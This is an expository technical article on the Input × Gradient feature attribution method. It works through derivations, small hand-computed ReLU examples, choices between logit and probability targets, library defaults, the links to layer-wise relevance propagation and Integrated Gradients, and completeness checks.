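# Input × Gradient attribution: computing it, checking it, and the limits of causal claims about single neurons

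## What an attribution score is and how Input × Gradient defines one

Input × Gradient is a method for explaining a neural network's output on a single input. It gives each part of the input an attribution score, which is the value of that part multiplied by the gradient of the output with respect to it. The parts might be the pixels of an image, or a patient's age and blood pressure in a table of medical records. Researchers usually take a positive score to mean that the part raised the output and a negative score to mean that the part lowered it. The method is also called Gradient × Input or G×I. It is one of the oldest feature attribution methods and one of those that need the least compute, and many later methods are refinements of it.

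### Networks, neurons and gradients

After training, a neural network is a fixed function f that takes a list of numbers x = (x_1, …, x_n), the input features, and returns one or more numbers. It computes its output using small units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies the numbers it receives by its weights, adds up the products and a constant called its bias, and applies a simple nonlinear function to the total. For example, if a neuron with weights 2 and −1 and a bias of 1 receives 3 and 4, its total is 2·3 − 1·4 + 1 = 3.

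The most common nonlinear function is the ReLU (rectified linear unit), which keeps a positive total unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero. With a ReLU, the neuron just described outputs 3. If it received 3 and 9 instead, its total would be −2 and its output 0. The sigmoid, an older choice, maps any total z to a number between 0 and 1 using the formula 1/(1 + e^−z), so a total of 3 becomes about 0.95. The function's output is the neuron's activation on that input. Neurons are arranged in layers, each feeding the next, and those between the input and the output are called hidden neurons.

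A network that sorts inputs into classes produces a raw score for each class, called a logit. Softmax then turns the logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by their sum. For example, logits of 2 and 0 become probabilities of about 0.88 and 0.12. An attribution method explains a single number, so its user picks one output, often the logit of one class. From here on, f(x) stands for that number.

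The gradient of f is the list of its partial derivatives, ∂f/∂x_1 to ∂f/∂x_n. Each is the rate at which the output changes as one feature changes and the others stay fixed. If ∂f/∂x_1 is 4, raising x_1 by 0.01 raises the output by about 0.04. In a linear function, the derivatives are the coefficients and are the same everywhere, but in a network they depend on the input. For the neuron above, the derivatives at inputs 3 and 4 equal the weights, 2 and −1. At inputs 3 and 9, both are zero because the ReLU's output stays at zero when either input changes slightly.

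### Credit needs a baseline

*Feature Attribution from First Principles* (Taimeskhanov and Garreau, 2025) defines a feature attribution method as any rule that takes an input and a model and returns one number per feature. Even a rule that gave every feature the same score would satisfy this definition. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) uses a narrower one, in which a score is a feature's contribution to the prediction relative to a baseline, a second input that represents the feature's absence. The paper uses a baseline because people who blame a cause implicitly compare what happened with what would have happened without it.

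A network, however, needs a number in every input slot, so someone has to decide which number represents an absent input. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, suggest that users ask what they want to measure differences against. For images of handwritten digits on a black background, they used all zeros. For DNA sequences, they got sensible results from the background frequencies of the four letters, and also from averaging over shuffled copies of the sequence.

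### What would change the output, and what contributed to it

Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks*, give an example with no network in it at all. A linear model predicts an investor's total capital in ten years from two investments:

C = 1.05·x_1 + 10·x_2

The gradients are 1.05 and 10, so the next dollar should go into the second investment, which returns nearly ten times as much per dollar regardless of how much the investor has already put in. Multiplying each gradient by the amount invested shows where the final capital came from. If the investor put $100,000 into the first investment and $1,000 into the second, the first supplied 1.05 × 100,000 = $105,000 of the final $115,000, and the second supplied 10 × 1,000 = $10,000. (The paper prints 1,000 for the last figure, which must be a slip,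 since the two parts have to add up to 115,000.) The first investment therefore supplied most of the final capital, even though the second returns more per dollar.

Both rankings are correct, but they have different uses. The gradient is needed to fool an image classifier with the smallest possible alteration, as Ancona and colleagues point out. Measuring how a feature's presence affected the output requires the product of gradient and value, which in a linear model is exactly the Input × Gradient score.

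Papers disagree on which of the two quantities is "local" and which is "global". Ancona and colleagues call the gradient a local attribution, because it describes small changes around the input, and the product a global one. Koenen and Wright (2023), in *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks with the Package innsight*, call a linear model's coefficient global, because it holds for every input, and the coefficient times the input value local, because it belongs to a single case. Higgs, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression*, use the clearer terms "sensitivity" and "attribution".

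Higgs and colleagues also measured how much the two differ in a trained network. They trained a small ReLU network to forecast the Lorenz-63 system, three equations in x, y and z that meteorologists use as a standard example of chaos. The system's state circles around one of two lobes and occasionally crosses to the other. Sensitivity is highest between the lobes, where a small change determines which lobe the state goes to next. But x and y are close to zero there, so Input × Gradient gives them very small scores. Over 500 sampled states, the signed scores of the sensitivity family and of the family that includes Input × Gradient were almost uncorrelated, with coefficients from −0.08 to 0.02. Ignoring the signs raised the correlation to 0.35 at most. We can't infer the correlations for an image classifier from a system with three inputs, but the experiment shows that the reversal in the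 investment example doesn't depend on conveniently chosen numbers, and that reading a gradient as a contribution can be badly misleading.

### The definition and its derivation

The Input × Gradient score of feature i is

x_i · ∂f/∂x_i

with the derivative taken at the present input. In a linear model, f(x) = b + w_1·x_1 + … + w_n·x_n, the score is w_i·x_i. That is precisely what the feature adds to the total, and precisely how far the output would fall if x_i became zero. Analysts have long inspected linear models in this way, as The Unofficial Google Data Science Blog's *Attributing a deep network's prediction to its input features* recounts. A network has no single coefficient for each feature, but it does have a gradient at each input, and Sundararajan and colleagues call the product "a reasonable starting point" for an attribution method.

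What the product estimates in a network follows from a first-order Taylor expansion, the approximation of a function near a point by a straight line or plane. For an input z close to x,

f(z) ≈ f(x) + Σ_j ∂f/∂x_j · (z_j − x_j).

Let z be the same as x except that feature i is zero. Every difference z_j − x_j vanishes apart from the one for feature i, which is −x_i. What remains is f(z) ≈ f(x) − x_i · ∂f/∂x_i, and after rearrangement

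f(x) − f(x with x_i = 0) ≈ x_i · ∂f/∂x_i.

A feature's score estimates how much the output would fall if one set that feature to zero and left the others unchanged. A negative score predicts a rise. The sum of the scores approximates f(x) − f(0), the fall in output from setting all the features to zero at once. Koenen and Wright derive the method from this approximation of the sum. They note that it drops the expansion's error term, and that the expansion is reliable only near x, while zero may be far from x.

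For the neuron from earlier, the estimate is exact for one input and twice the actual change for the other. At inputs 3 and 4 its output is 3, and the scores are 3·2 = 6 and 4·(−1) = −4. Setting the second input to zero raises the output by 4, to 7, as the score predicts. Setting only the first input to zero lowers the total to −3, which the ReLU cuts off at 0, so the output falls by 3, half of what the score predicts. The score is wrong here because the gradient at the current input doesn't reflect the ReLU's kink, which lies between that input and zero.

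Curvature causes the same error in smooth functions. For f(x) = x² at x = 3, the derivative is 6 and the score is 18, but setting x to zero lowers the output by only 9. *A Unified Taylor Framework for Revisiting Attribution Methods* (2020) proves that the true effect of zeroing one feature is the Input × Gradient score plus the higher-order terms of the Taylor expansion that involve only that feature. Here the only such term is −9, which gives the correct effect of 18 − 9 = 9. Terms that mix several features are zero because the other features don't change. Integrated Gradients, which Sundararajan and colleagues went on to propose, handles kinks and curvature by averaging the gradient along the path from the baseline to the input.

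Zero is therefore the implicit baseline of Input × Gradient, which Shrikumar et al. (2017) made explicit. A feature whose value is zero gets a score of zero, however large the gradient. That is reasonable for a black background pixel in an image of a digit, but much less so for a temperature of 0 °C, which is an ordinary point on the scale.

One reason to keep using Input × Gradient despite these errors is that it takes little compute. Another is a theorem by Taimeskhanov and Garreau. It covers every attribution method whose scores add up to the change in output from a baseline, are zero for features that never affect the output, and combine linearly when models do. If the model is smooth and the scores do not jump when the model changes slightly, any such method returns the gradient times the input's difference from the baseline, plus a remainder. The bound on the remainder shrinks as the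 model's curvature decreases and is zero for a linear model. With a baseline of zero, the main term is Input × Gradient, so on a nearly linear model the more elaborate methods can differ from it only slightly. Deep networks can be far from linear, in which case the theorem allows much larger differences.

### Origins, and the step to hidden neurons

The saliency map is the immediate predecessor of Input × Gradient. In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) computed the gradient of a class score with respect to every pixel of an image and displayed its absolute value, using the largest value across the three colour channels. The score is most sensitive to the brightest pixels, where a small change would move it the most. Taking the absolute value removes the distinction between evidence for a class and evidence against it.

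Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues (2016), in *Not Just A Black Box*, then multiplied the gradient by the input. They used this product as a baseline for their own method, DeepLIFT, which compares each neuron's activation with its activation on a reference input. In one trial, they trained a network to recognise DNA sequences that contained two short patterns, GATA and CAGATG. Their encoding gives each position four slots, with a 1 for the letter present and a 0 for each of the other three, so the product at each position is the gradient for the letter present. In the sequence they plotted, DeepLIFT found both patterns, but the product missed GATA.

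On images, however, they reported that the product substantially improved saliency maps. Ancona and colleagues say the method was first proposed to sharpen such maps, but caution that it is unclear how much of the sharpness comes from the original picture. Multiplying a blurry map by a sharp photograph gives the map the photograph's edges, whether or not the network used them.

The 2016 paper by Shrikumar and colleagues is the usual citation for Input × Gradient, but the credit is open to dispute. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026) credits Denil and colleagues, who in 2014 scaled gradients by word embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words inside a language model. Shrikumar and colleagues themselves showed in 2016 that an existing method, layer-wise relevance propagation, reduces to the same product in networks with piecewise linear activations, as long as the calculation includes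 the biases.

In the formula, x_i can also be a hidden neuron's activation, multiplied by the gradient of the output with respect to that activation. Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability*, argue that scoring features and scoring internal components are fundamentally the same problem. Extending the formula to neurons encourages causal language. For example, Melander, Alaoui and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition*, call a hidden unit's contribution to the output "a direct causal measure". Determining whether a neuron brought about a decision requires separate tests, in which someone alters the neuron and reruns the network.

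## Computing the scores and choosing what to explain

Any software that can train a neural network can also compute Input × Gradient, because training relies on the same kind of derivatives. The procedure has five steps:

1. Run the network on the input (the forward pass).
2. Pick one number from the output.
3. Work backwards from that number, layer by layer, using the chain rule, to find its derivative with respect to every input number (the backward pass, or backpropagation).
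4. Multiply each input number by its derivative.
5. Where several numbers make up one pixel or one word, add up their products.

In pseudocode:

```
output = network(x)                    # forward pass
s      = output[target]                # one number
grad   = derivative of s w.r.t. x      # backward pass
scores = x * grad                      # element by element
totals = sum of scores within each pixel or token
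```

A single backward pass gives the derivatives for all the features, so Input × Gradient takes one forward and one backward pass however many features the input has. Explaining a second output of the same network takes another backward pass. Zeroing the features one at a time and measuring the effect takes a new forward pass for each, or 50,176 passes for an image of 224 by 224 pixels. Ancona and colleagues mention a method of this kind that can take hours for a single image. *ABLE* (2026), which compares large language models by their attribution scores, uses Input × Gradient because it takes little compute and because a gradient-based formula is easier to analyse mathematically.

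### A network small enough to work by hand

The running example from here on is a network with two inputs and two hidden neurons:

h_1 = ReLU(x_1 + x_2 − 1)

h_2 = ReLU(x_1 − x_2)

f = 2·h_1 + h_2

For the input x = (3, 1), the hidden neurons' totals in the forward pass are 3 + 1 − 1 = 3 and 3 − 1 = 2. Both are positive, so the ReLUs leave them unchanged, and the output is f = 2·3 + 2 = 8.

The backward pass starts at the output, which rises by 2 for each unit of h_1 and by 1 for each unit of h_2. An active ReLU has a derivative of 1, so it passes these rates on as they are. Raising x_1 raises both hidden neurons, while raising x_2 raises h_1 and lowers h_2:

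∂f/∂x_1 = 2·1 + 1·1 = 3

∂f/∂x_2 = 2·1 + 1·(−1) = 1

The scores are 3·3 = 9 for x_1 and 1·1 = 1 for x_2. The score for x_2 is a net figure because x_2 adds 2 through the first hidden neuron and subtracts 1 through the second. The scores sum to 10, but the output is 8. The difference comes from the bias of −1 in the first neuron.

### Which output to explain

In a classifier, the number chosen in the second step could be a class's logit, its probability, the logarithm of that probability, or the difference between two logits. To compare these options, let f be the logit of one class, and let a second class have the logit g = 3·x_1 − 3, which is 6 at our input. Softmax depends only on the difference between the logits, so logits of 8 and 6 give the first class a probability p of about 0.88, just as 2 and 0 would.

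| Number explained | Score of x_1 | Score of x_2 |
|---|---|---|
| Logit, f | 9 | 1 |
| Difference of logits, f − g | 0 | 1 |
| Log-probability, ln p | 0 | 0.12 |
| Probability, p | 0 | 0.105 |

Most of the first logit comes from x_1, but x_1 raises both logits at the same rate, so near this input it doesn't affect which class wins. Explaining why the first class scored higher than the second requires one of the lower three rows, because the top row shows only what contributed to the first logit.

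The lower rows differ only in scale. With two classes, the gradient of the probability is the gradient of f − g multiplied by p(1 − p), here 0.105. For the log-probability the factor is 1 − p, here 0.12. Both factors shrink towards zero as the network becomes confident, which is one way to end up with tiny scores. For any number of classes with logits z_i and probabilities p_i, the derivative of softmax, which Lerma and Lucas, in *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?*, work out in full, gives

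∂p_c/∂x = p_c · (∂z_c/∂x − Σ_i p_i · ∂z_i/∂x).

The bracket is the gradient of the log-probability. It is the gradient of class c's logit minus the probability-weighted average of the gradients of all the logits. Multiplying by p_c scales every feature's score by the same positive number, so Input × Gradient ranks the features in the same order for the probability as for the log-probability.

The log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), also give that order, and they avoid the shrinking factor. With two classes, they equal the difference of the logits. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) argues for log-odds in a related task, tracing a language model's predictions to its training examples. Unlike the gradient of the log-probability with respect to the logits, the gradient of the log-odds doesn't have to vanish as p approaches 1. The scale matters most when scores from several outputs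 are added together. *ABLE* explains the total log-probability of a multiple-choice answer, summed over its tokens (the words and word fragments a language model reads and writes). In the summed scores, a token predicted with probability 0.99 has a factor of 0.01 and one predicted with probability 0.5 has a factor of 0.5, so the total mostly reflects the tokens to which the model gave lower probabilities.

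Nguyen (2026), in *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, measured how much the choice matters in a real language model, using 120 factual questions. The rankings of the prompt's tokens for the logit and for the log-probability had a rank correlation of only 0.57, where 1 would mean the same order. The rankings for the log-probability and the probability agreed even less, at 0.47. These two could differ because Nguyen used Integrated Gradients, which averages gradients along a path on which p changes. Input × Gradient uses a single gradient, so its rankings for the two must match, as argued above.

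Lerma and Lucas argue against using the plain logit. Adding the same quantity, say 5·x_2, to both logits in the example leaves the probabilities unchanged on every input but raises the logit score of x_2 from 1 to 6. The usual training loss depends only on the probabilities, so it does not constrain this shared quantity, and two equally good training runs could produce very different logit scores. Lerma and Lucas therefore favour probabilities in general, but say that logits may work better for methods prone to vanishing gradients. Input × Gradient is such a method because it uses a single gradient.

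In 2016, Shrikumar and colleagues avoided both problems by subtracting the average of the final-layer weights over all classes from each class's weights, then explaining the logit. This removes whatever the logits have in common without changing the probabilities. In the example, it gives scores of 0 and 0.5, half the scores for the difference of the logits. When there is an obvious rival class, explaining the difference is simpler and easier to interpret, and it is probably the best default for the question "why this class?".

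With language models, researchers call this a contrastive explanation and usually credit it to a 2022 paper by Yin and Neubig. *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods* (2024) does this for all six of its attribution methods by subtracting the scores for an alternative token from the scores for the target token. For Input × Gradient, this gives the same result as scoring the difference between the two outputs directly, because differentiation is linear. In an example from *Custom Attribution Targets for Contrastive Attribution*, a tutorial for Inseq, a library that explains text generation, a translation model turned "I said hi to the manager" into Italian with the masculine article "il". The contrast with the feminine "la", computed with plain gradients, attributed the choice mostly to the word "manager", which suggests a gender stereotype.

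### Explaining generated text

A language model makes a new prediction for every token, so its user also has to decide which token to explain. This can be a token the model would not have chosen. *Explanations of Large Language Models Explain Language Representations in the Brain* (2025) compares attribution scores with brain activity in people listening to stories. It explains the logit of the actual next word in the story, because the participants heard that word.

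The tokens a model has already written are part of its input for the next one, so they get scores too. In Nguyen's experiment, they received 29% of the total attribution (summing absolute values), and the question received 25%. Nguyen warns against concluding from such a result that the prompt hardly mattered, because the prompt may have determined those tokens.

If only the prompt matters, the generated tokens can be left out of the attribution. With Integrated Gradients, this changes the prompt tokens' scores because the generated text no longer varies along the path. In Nguyen's test, the new ranking of the prompt tokens had a correlation of only 0.63 with the old one. Input × Gradient has no path and uses the same gradient either way, so leaving out the generated tokens doesn't change the prompt tokens' scores.

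### From separate numbers to pixels and words

A pixel in a colour image consists of three numbers, for red, green and blue. A token enters the network as an embedding with hundreds or thousands of numbers. Input × Gradient scores each number separately, but people want one score per pixel or token.

Adding up a token's scores across its embedding dimensions is the choice that fits the method's derivation. The sum is a Taylor approximation of how far the output would fall if the token's whole embedding became zero. It equals the dot product of the embedding e and the gradient, which is how papers on language models usually write the method. Shrikumar and colleagues likewise summed over the colour channels.

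A sum keeps the sign, but large positive and negative scores can cancel. If a token's embedding had two dimensions, with scores of 5 and −5, the total would be 0, the same as for a token the network ignores. The L2 norm, the square root of the sum of squares, would be about 7.1, which shows that the scores are large but not whether the token raised or lowered the output. *A Multilingual Perspective Towards the Evaluation of Attribution Methods* (2022) notes that earlier studies had used both the L2 norm and the mean. The mean is the sum divided by the number of dimensions, so it ranks the tokens of a text exactly as the sum does.

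Cancellation can be serious in practice. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (Bastings, Ebert and colleagues, 2021) planted made-up tokens in movie reviews and online comments, and trained classifiers on data in which a planted token determined the label. These classifiers got almost every planted example right, while classifiers trained on the original data scored 50%, so the first group must have relied on the planted token. A good attribution method should rank that token first.

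In an LSTM, an older type of network that reads text one token at a time, Input × Gradient ranked the planted token first every time on all three datasets. In BERT, an early transformer (the type of network behind today's language models), it did so in only 29% to 59% of cases, depending on the dataset. Using the L2 norm of the gradient alone, without the input, raised this to 99% on BERT, while averaging the gradient's components with their signs gave 41%. These two scores differ only in how they combine the same components, so the signs must be responsible for the drop. The norm does not always work well, though, and on the LSTM it fell to 37% for the online comments. Bastings and colleagues trained each model once, and BERT is tiny by current standards, so the percentages may not carry over to newer models. For a language model, it is sensible to compute both a signed sum and a norm, and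 to distrust a low sum when the norm is high.

In the same experiment, Input × Gradient performed equally well with logits and with probabilities. This is expected for two-class models like these, which compute the probability by applying a sigmoid to the logit. Switching from the logit to the probability multiplies all the scores on an input by the same factor, p(1 − p), so their order doesn't change.

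When an input encodes symbols as ones and zeros, as in the DNA encoding described earlier, only the symbol present can have a nonzero score. Summing over the four DNA slots therefore loses nothing, but the score doesn't show what would happen if another letter replaced the one present. Subtracting the gradient for A from the gradient for C gives an estimate of the effect of replacing an A with a C.

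### What the libraries do by default

Captum, an attribution library for PyTorch, multiplies the input by the gradient without summing, so the result has the same shape as the input. The user supplies the model and the index of the output to explain. If the model ends in a softmax, as in the example in Captum's own code, the scores explain a probability. For language models, Captum has a separate class that always explains the log-probability and sums over the embedding dimensions. This class runs once for each output token and discards the scores of the tokens generated before that token.

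By default, Inseq explains the next token's probability. The softmax can affect the scores. In the table above, x_1 has a score of 9 for the logit and 0 for the probability. Inseq's tutorial justifies the default by saying that most studies use logits and, incorrectly, that the softmax doesn't affect the scores.

Xplique's *Gradient ⊙ Input*, the documentation for an image-oriented library, recommends using the layer before the softmax, but the default is the last layer, even if that is the softmax. The library also averages scores over the colour channels, which preserves the ranking of the pixels but makes each score a third of the sum. This matters when comparing the total with the output. Interpreto's *Integrated Gradients* lists logits as the default for that library's version of the method. The library averages token scores to get a score for each word, so a word with three tokens scoring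 3, 0 and 0 gets 1 and ranks below a one-token word scoring 2. Summing would reverse that order.

Two packages can thus give different scores even when both work correctly. A published score is hard to interpret unless its author states which output it explains and how they combined the numbers.

### The same scores from layer-wise relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) distributes the output backward through the network. Each neuron's share is divided among its inputs in proportion to how much each contributed to the neuron's total. LRP looks quite different from Input × Gradient because this procedure is described without gradients.

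In the running example, the output of 8 is the sum of 2·3 = 6 from h_1 and 2 from h_2, so the hidden neurons' scores are 6 and 2. The total in h_1 was 3 + 1 − 1 = 3, so x_1's share of the 6 is 3/3, or 6, and x_2's share is 1/3, or 2. The remaining −2 goes to the bias. The total in h_2 was 3 − 1 = 2, so x_1's share of the 2 is 3/2, or 3, and x_2's share is −1/2, or −1. The scores are therefore 6 + 3 = 9 for x_1 and 2 − 1 = 1 for x_2, the same as their Input × Gradient scores.

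To see why, follow the share that passes from x_i through one hidden neuron j to the output. Write w_ij for the weight into the neuron, z_j for its total, h_j for its activation and v_j for its weight in the output. The share is

(x_i·w_ij / z_j) · (h_j·v_j / f) · f.

The two f's cancel. An active ReLU leaves its total unchanged, so h_j equals z_j and they cancel as well. This leaves x_i·w_ij·v_j, the input times the product of the weights along the path. The chain rule computes the gradient by adding up these products of weights over all the active neurons, so the total is x_i · ∂f/∂x_i. An inactive ReLU has zero activation, so it passes nothing back, and its derivative is also zero. In deeper networks, each additional layer adds a denominator that cancels in the same way.

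The equality holds for the basic form of LRP, which includes the bias in the denominators. If we left out the bias and divided h_1's 6 by 3 + 1 = 4, the scores for x_1 and x_2 would be 7.5 and 0.5. LRP software also adds a small constant to each denominator to avoid dividing by numbers near zero. Input × Gradient has no denominators, so for a ReLU network it is the simpler way to get the same numbers.

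With other activation functions, h_j and z_j no longer cancel. Ancona and colleagues showed that LRP then amounts to backpropagation with the ratio h_j/z_j in place of each neuron's derivative. For a sigmoid with a total of 0.01, the ratio is about 50 and the derivative is 0.25. For softplus, ln(1 + e^z), a smooth version of the ReLU, the ratio is about 70 and the derivative 0.5 at the same total. Both functions are well above zero when their total is zero, so the ratio becomes very large when the total is close to zero. In image classifiers with these activations, Ancona and colleagues found that LRP concentrated the scores on a few features and failed to give meaningful results.

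The ratio also makes LRP depend on how a network computes its output. A network can compute the sigmoid function, σ(x), with a single sigmoid neuron, or with a tanh neuron (tanh is an S-shaped function from −1 to 1) followed by a linear output, since σ(x) = 0.5 + 0.5·tanh(x/2). At x = 2 both networks output 0.88. LRP gives the input a score of 0.88 in the first network and 0.38 in the second, where the remaining 0.5 is assigned to the output's bias. Input × Gradient gives 0.21 in both, because the two networks compute the same function and so have the same derivative. Giving the same scores to networks that compute the same function is called implementation invariance. Captum's *Algorithm Descriptions* names it as one of the two axioms behind Integrated Gradients.

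Implementation invariance guarantees equal scores only for networks that agree on all inputs near the one being explained, including inputs that never occur. Suppose a DNA model's first layer has weights of 2, 0, 0 and 0 for the letters A, C, G and T at some position, and passes its total straight to the output. An A there scores 2. Now add 5 to all four weights and subtract 5 from the bias. Exactly one letter is present at each position, so the output is unchanged for every possible sequence, but the A now scores 7. Shrikumar and colleagues recommend subtracting the average of the four weights from each weight and adding it to the bias before computing scores. The A then scores 1.5 in both versions of the model.

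## Checking whether the scores add up to the output

In the running example, the scores of 9 and 1 add up to 10, but the output is 8. People tend to read attribution scores as shares of the output, which should add up to the whole. Completeness formalizes this by requiring the scores to sum to the output at the input minus the output at the baseline. For Input × Gradient the baseline is zero, so the scores should sum to f(x) − f(0). Our network outputs 0 when both inputs are 0, so a complete method's scores would sum to 8. The check takes only one extra forward pass, to find f(0), and in simple networks one can work out exactly where the gap comes from.

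### What the scores add up to

Multiply the whole input by a number α and follow the output as α changes. Feature i then has the value α·x_i, which changes at the rate x_i. By the chain rule,

d/dα f(αx) = Σ_i x_i · ∂f/∂x_i,

with the derivatives on the right taken at αx. At α = 1 the right-hand side is the sum of the Input × Gradient scores. The sum is therefore the rate at which the output grows as the whole input is scaled up, and it equals the output only if the two grow in proportion.

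In the running example, raising both inputs by 1%, to 3.03 and 1.01, raises the output from 8 to 8.10. Dividing the increase of 0.10 by 0.01 gives 10, the sum of the scores. This check works for any network with a gradient and needs only two forward passes, so it is also a quick way to test code. If the result doesn't match the sum of the scores, the usual cause is a bug, such as taking the gradient with respect to the wrong layer.

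The identity gives the sum for several kinds of function:

| Function | Output at αx | Sum of the scores |
|---|---|---|
| Linear model, w·x + b | α·(w·x) + b | f(x) − b |
| ReLU network without biases | α·f(x) | f(x) |
| Homogeneous of degree k | α^k·f(x) | k·f(x) |
| Unaffected by scale (degree 0) | f(x) | 0 |
| ReLU network with biases | no single formula | f(x) minus the contribution of the active biases |

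The linear model passes the check because b is its output at zero. A ReLU network without biases also passes because it is homogeneous. Multiplying the input by a positive factor multiplies each neuron's weighted sum by the same factor, and the ReLU preserves that factor, so the network's output is multiplied by it too.

The function x² from earlier has degree 2, and its score of 18 at x = 3 is twice its output of 9. The product x_1·x_2·x_3 has degree 3. At (2, 3, 4) it equals 24, and each of the three features gets a score of 24, so the scores sum to 72, three times the output. Each score still correctly estimates the effect of removing its feature, because setting any one factor to zero lowers the output by 24. When several features are all necessary, their individual effects can't be shares of a fixed total. If the scores don't sum to the output, that is a reason not to read them as shares,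 but the individual scores may still be accurate.

### The share of the biases

For the network in our running example, the output along the line from (0, 0) to (3, 1) is 2α up to α = 1/4, while the first hidden neuron, h_1, is inactive, and 10α − 2 after that. The slope at the input is 10, but the line with that slope equals −2 at α = 0, where the actual output is 0. The −2 is the bias of h_1 (−1) times its output weight (2).

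Any ReLU network with biases behaves like this. Around a given input it is a linear function plus a constant, and the constant comes from the biases of the active neurons. Srinivas and Fleuret (2019), in *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization*, write the output as

f(x) = Σ_i x_i · ∂f/∂x_i + Σ_j b_j · ∂f/∂b_j,

where b_j runs over all the biases. To see why, treat the biases as additional inputs. Scaling the real inputs and the biases together by α scales every neuron's total by α, so the network is homogeneous in the longer list, and the scores over that list must sum to the output. Inactive neurons drop out because the output has zero gradient with respect to their biases. In the running example, the formula gives 10 + (−1)·2 = 8.

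Srinivas and Fleuret use the name full-gradients for the feature scores and the bias contributions together, which add up to the output. In a convolutional network (an image network that applies the same small filter at every position), a bias also acts at every position, so its contributions form an image-shaped map. Their FullGrad heatmap combines these bias maps with the map of input scores.

Some contributions behave like biases although no bias appears in the code. The sigmoid neuron from earlier had an output of 0.88 but an Input × Gradient score of 0.21, and the remaining 0.67 is an implicit bias. Batch normalisation, a layer that shifts and rescales activations using averages stored during training, also adds implicit biases. Srinivas and Fleuret observed that these are often much larger than the explicit ones. A network with small bias parameters can therefore still have a large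 gap between its summed scores and its output.

A small gap is weak evidence that the scores are right. Two biases can contribute 50 and −50, which cancel and leave the sum correct. Different sets of scores can also have the same correct total. In our example, scores of 5 and 3 would sum to 8, and so would scores of 100 and −92.

### Integrated Gradients

Integrated Gradients, the method of Sundararajan and colleagues, is complete for practically any network. For an input x and a baseline x′, the score of feature i is

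IG_i = (x_i − x′_i) · ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂x_i (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα.

The integral is the average of the gradient along the straight line from the baseline x′ to the input x. Completeness again follows from the chain rule. At each point on the line, multiplying each partial derivative by x_i − x′_i and summing over the features gives the rate at which the output changes along the line. Integrating this rate from the baseline to the input gives the total change, f(x) − f(x′).

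In the running example, the baseline is zero. On the first quarter of the line, only the second hidden neuron is active, and the gradient is (1, −1). On the other three quarters, the gradient is (3, 1). The average gradient is therefore ¼·1 + ¾·3 = 2.5 for x_1 and ¼·(−1) + ¾·1 = 0.5 for x_2. Multiplying these by the inputs, 3 and 1, gives scores of 7.5 and 0.5, which sum to 8 as they should.

Layer-wise relevance propagation gave the same two numbers earlier when we left the bias out of its denominators. The two methods agree here because a hidden neuron with a negative bias is active on only part of the line, three quarters in this case, and leaving out the bias multiplies its share by the same fraction. They can differ if a bias is positive or the network has more layers.

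Software approximates the integral with a sum over m equally spaced points. With one point, at the input itself, and a zero baseline, the result is Input × Gradient. In our example, ten points give attributions of 7.8 and 0.6, which add up to 8.4, and fifty points give a total of 8.08. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points were usually enough to approximate the integral within 5%, though they used 100 to 1,000 for a translation model. They recommend comparing the total with f(x) − f(x′) and adding points if the two disagree. This check tests the numerical approximation, because attributions from the exact integral always add up to f(x) − f(x′).

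Guaranteeing completeness takes extra computing time and can also distort the relative importance of inputs. Srinivas and Fleuret illustrate this with a function that equals x_1 + 3·x_2 when both inputs are at most 1, 3·x_1 + x_2 when both are above 1, and 0 otherwise. At (1.5, 1.5), (2, 2) and (4, 4), the second formula applies, and x_1 has three times the effect of x_2. Integrated Gradients gives scores of (2.5, 3.5), (4, 4) and (10, 6), so x_2 looks more important at the first point and less important at the last. This happens because the path to each point starts in the region where x_2 matters more, and that region makes up a larger share of a shorter path. Input × Gradient gives x_1 three times the score of x_2 at all three points. Its scores also sum to the output at these points, but only because the second formula has no constant term.

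At (2, 2), for instance, its scores are 6 and 2, and the output is 8. Adding a constant to the second formula changes the output but not the scores, so the scores no longer add up to the output.

Srinivas and Fleuret prove that this conflict is general. No method that returns one score per feature can be complete for every piecewise linear function and also depend only on the linear piece that contains the input. Each linear piece has one weight per feature plus a constant, and a list of one score per feature has no separate entry for the constant. Integrated Gradients distributes the constant over the features according to the path, Input × Gradient drops it, and full-gradients list it separately.

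### When the two methods agree

On a homogeneous network, Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline and Input × Gradient give the same scores. The proof takes three lines. Suppose f(αx) = α^k·f(x) for every positive α. Differentiating both sides with respect to x_i and dividing by α gives

∂f/∂x_i (αx) = α^(k−1) · ∂f/∂x_i (x).

Putting this into the integral, with x′ = 0, gives

IG_i = x_i · ∂f/∂x_i (x) · ∫₀¹ α^(k−1) dα = (1/k) · x_i · ∂f/∂x_i (x).

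For a ReLU network without biases, k is 1 and the gradient is constant along the line, so averaging it changes nothing. If we remove the bias from the example network, the output becomes 10 and both methods give scores of 9 and 1.

Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2021), in *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks*, proved this result and tested it on image classifiers. They trained three well-known convolutional networks, each once with biases and once without, on ImageNet, a collection of about 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 categories. The table gives the average relative difference between the two methods' scores. It also gives the top-5 accuracy, which is the percentage of images whose correct label is among the network's five highest-scoring classes.

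| Network | Difference with biases | Difference without biases | Top-5 accuracy with biases | Top-5 accuracy without biases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 79.0% | 1.2% | 79.21% | 78.54% |
| VGG16 | 97.8% | 0.4% | 90.44% | 90.25% |
| ResNet-50 | 93.8% | 0.0% | 92.56% | 91.12% |

With biases, Input × Gradient and Integrated Gradients gave very different scores. Removing the biases left only the numerical error of the integral and lowered accuracy by 0.2 to 1.4 points. On the bias-free AlexNet, the two methods also got almost the same results in four tests that blur parts of the image in order of their scores. Input × Gradient needed one gradient, compared with 128 for Integrated Gradients.

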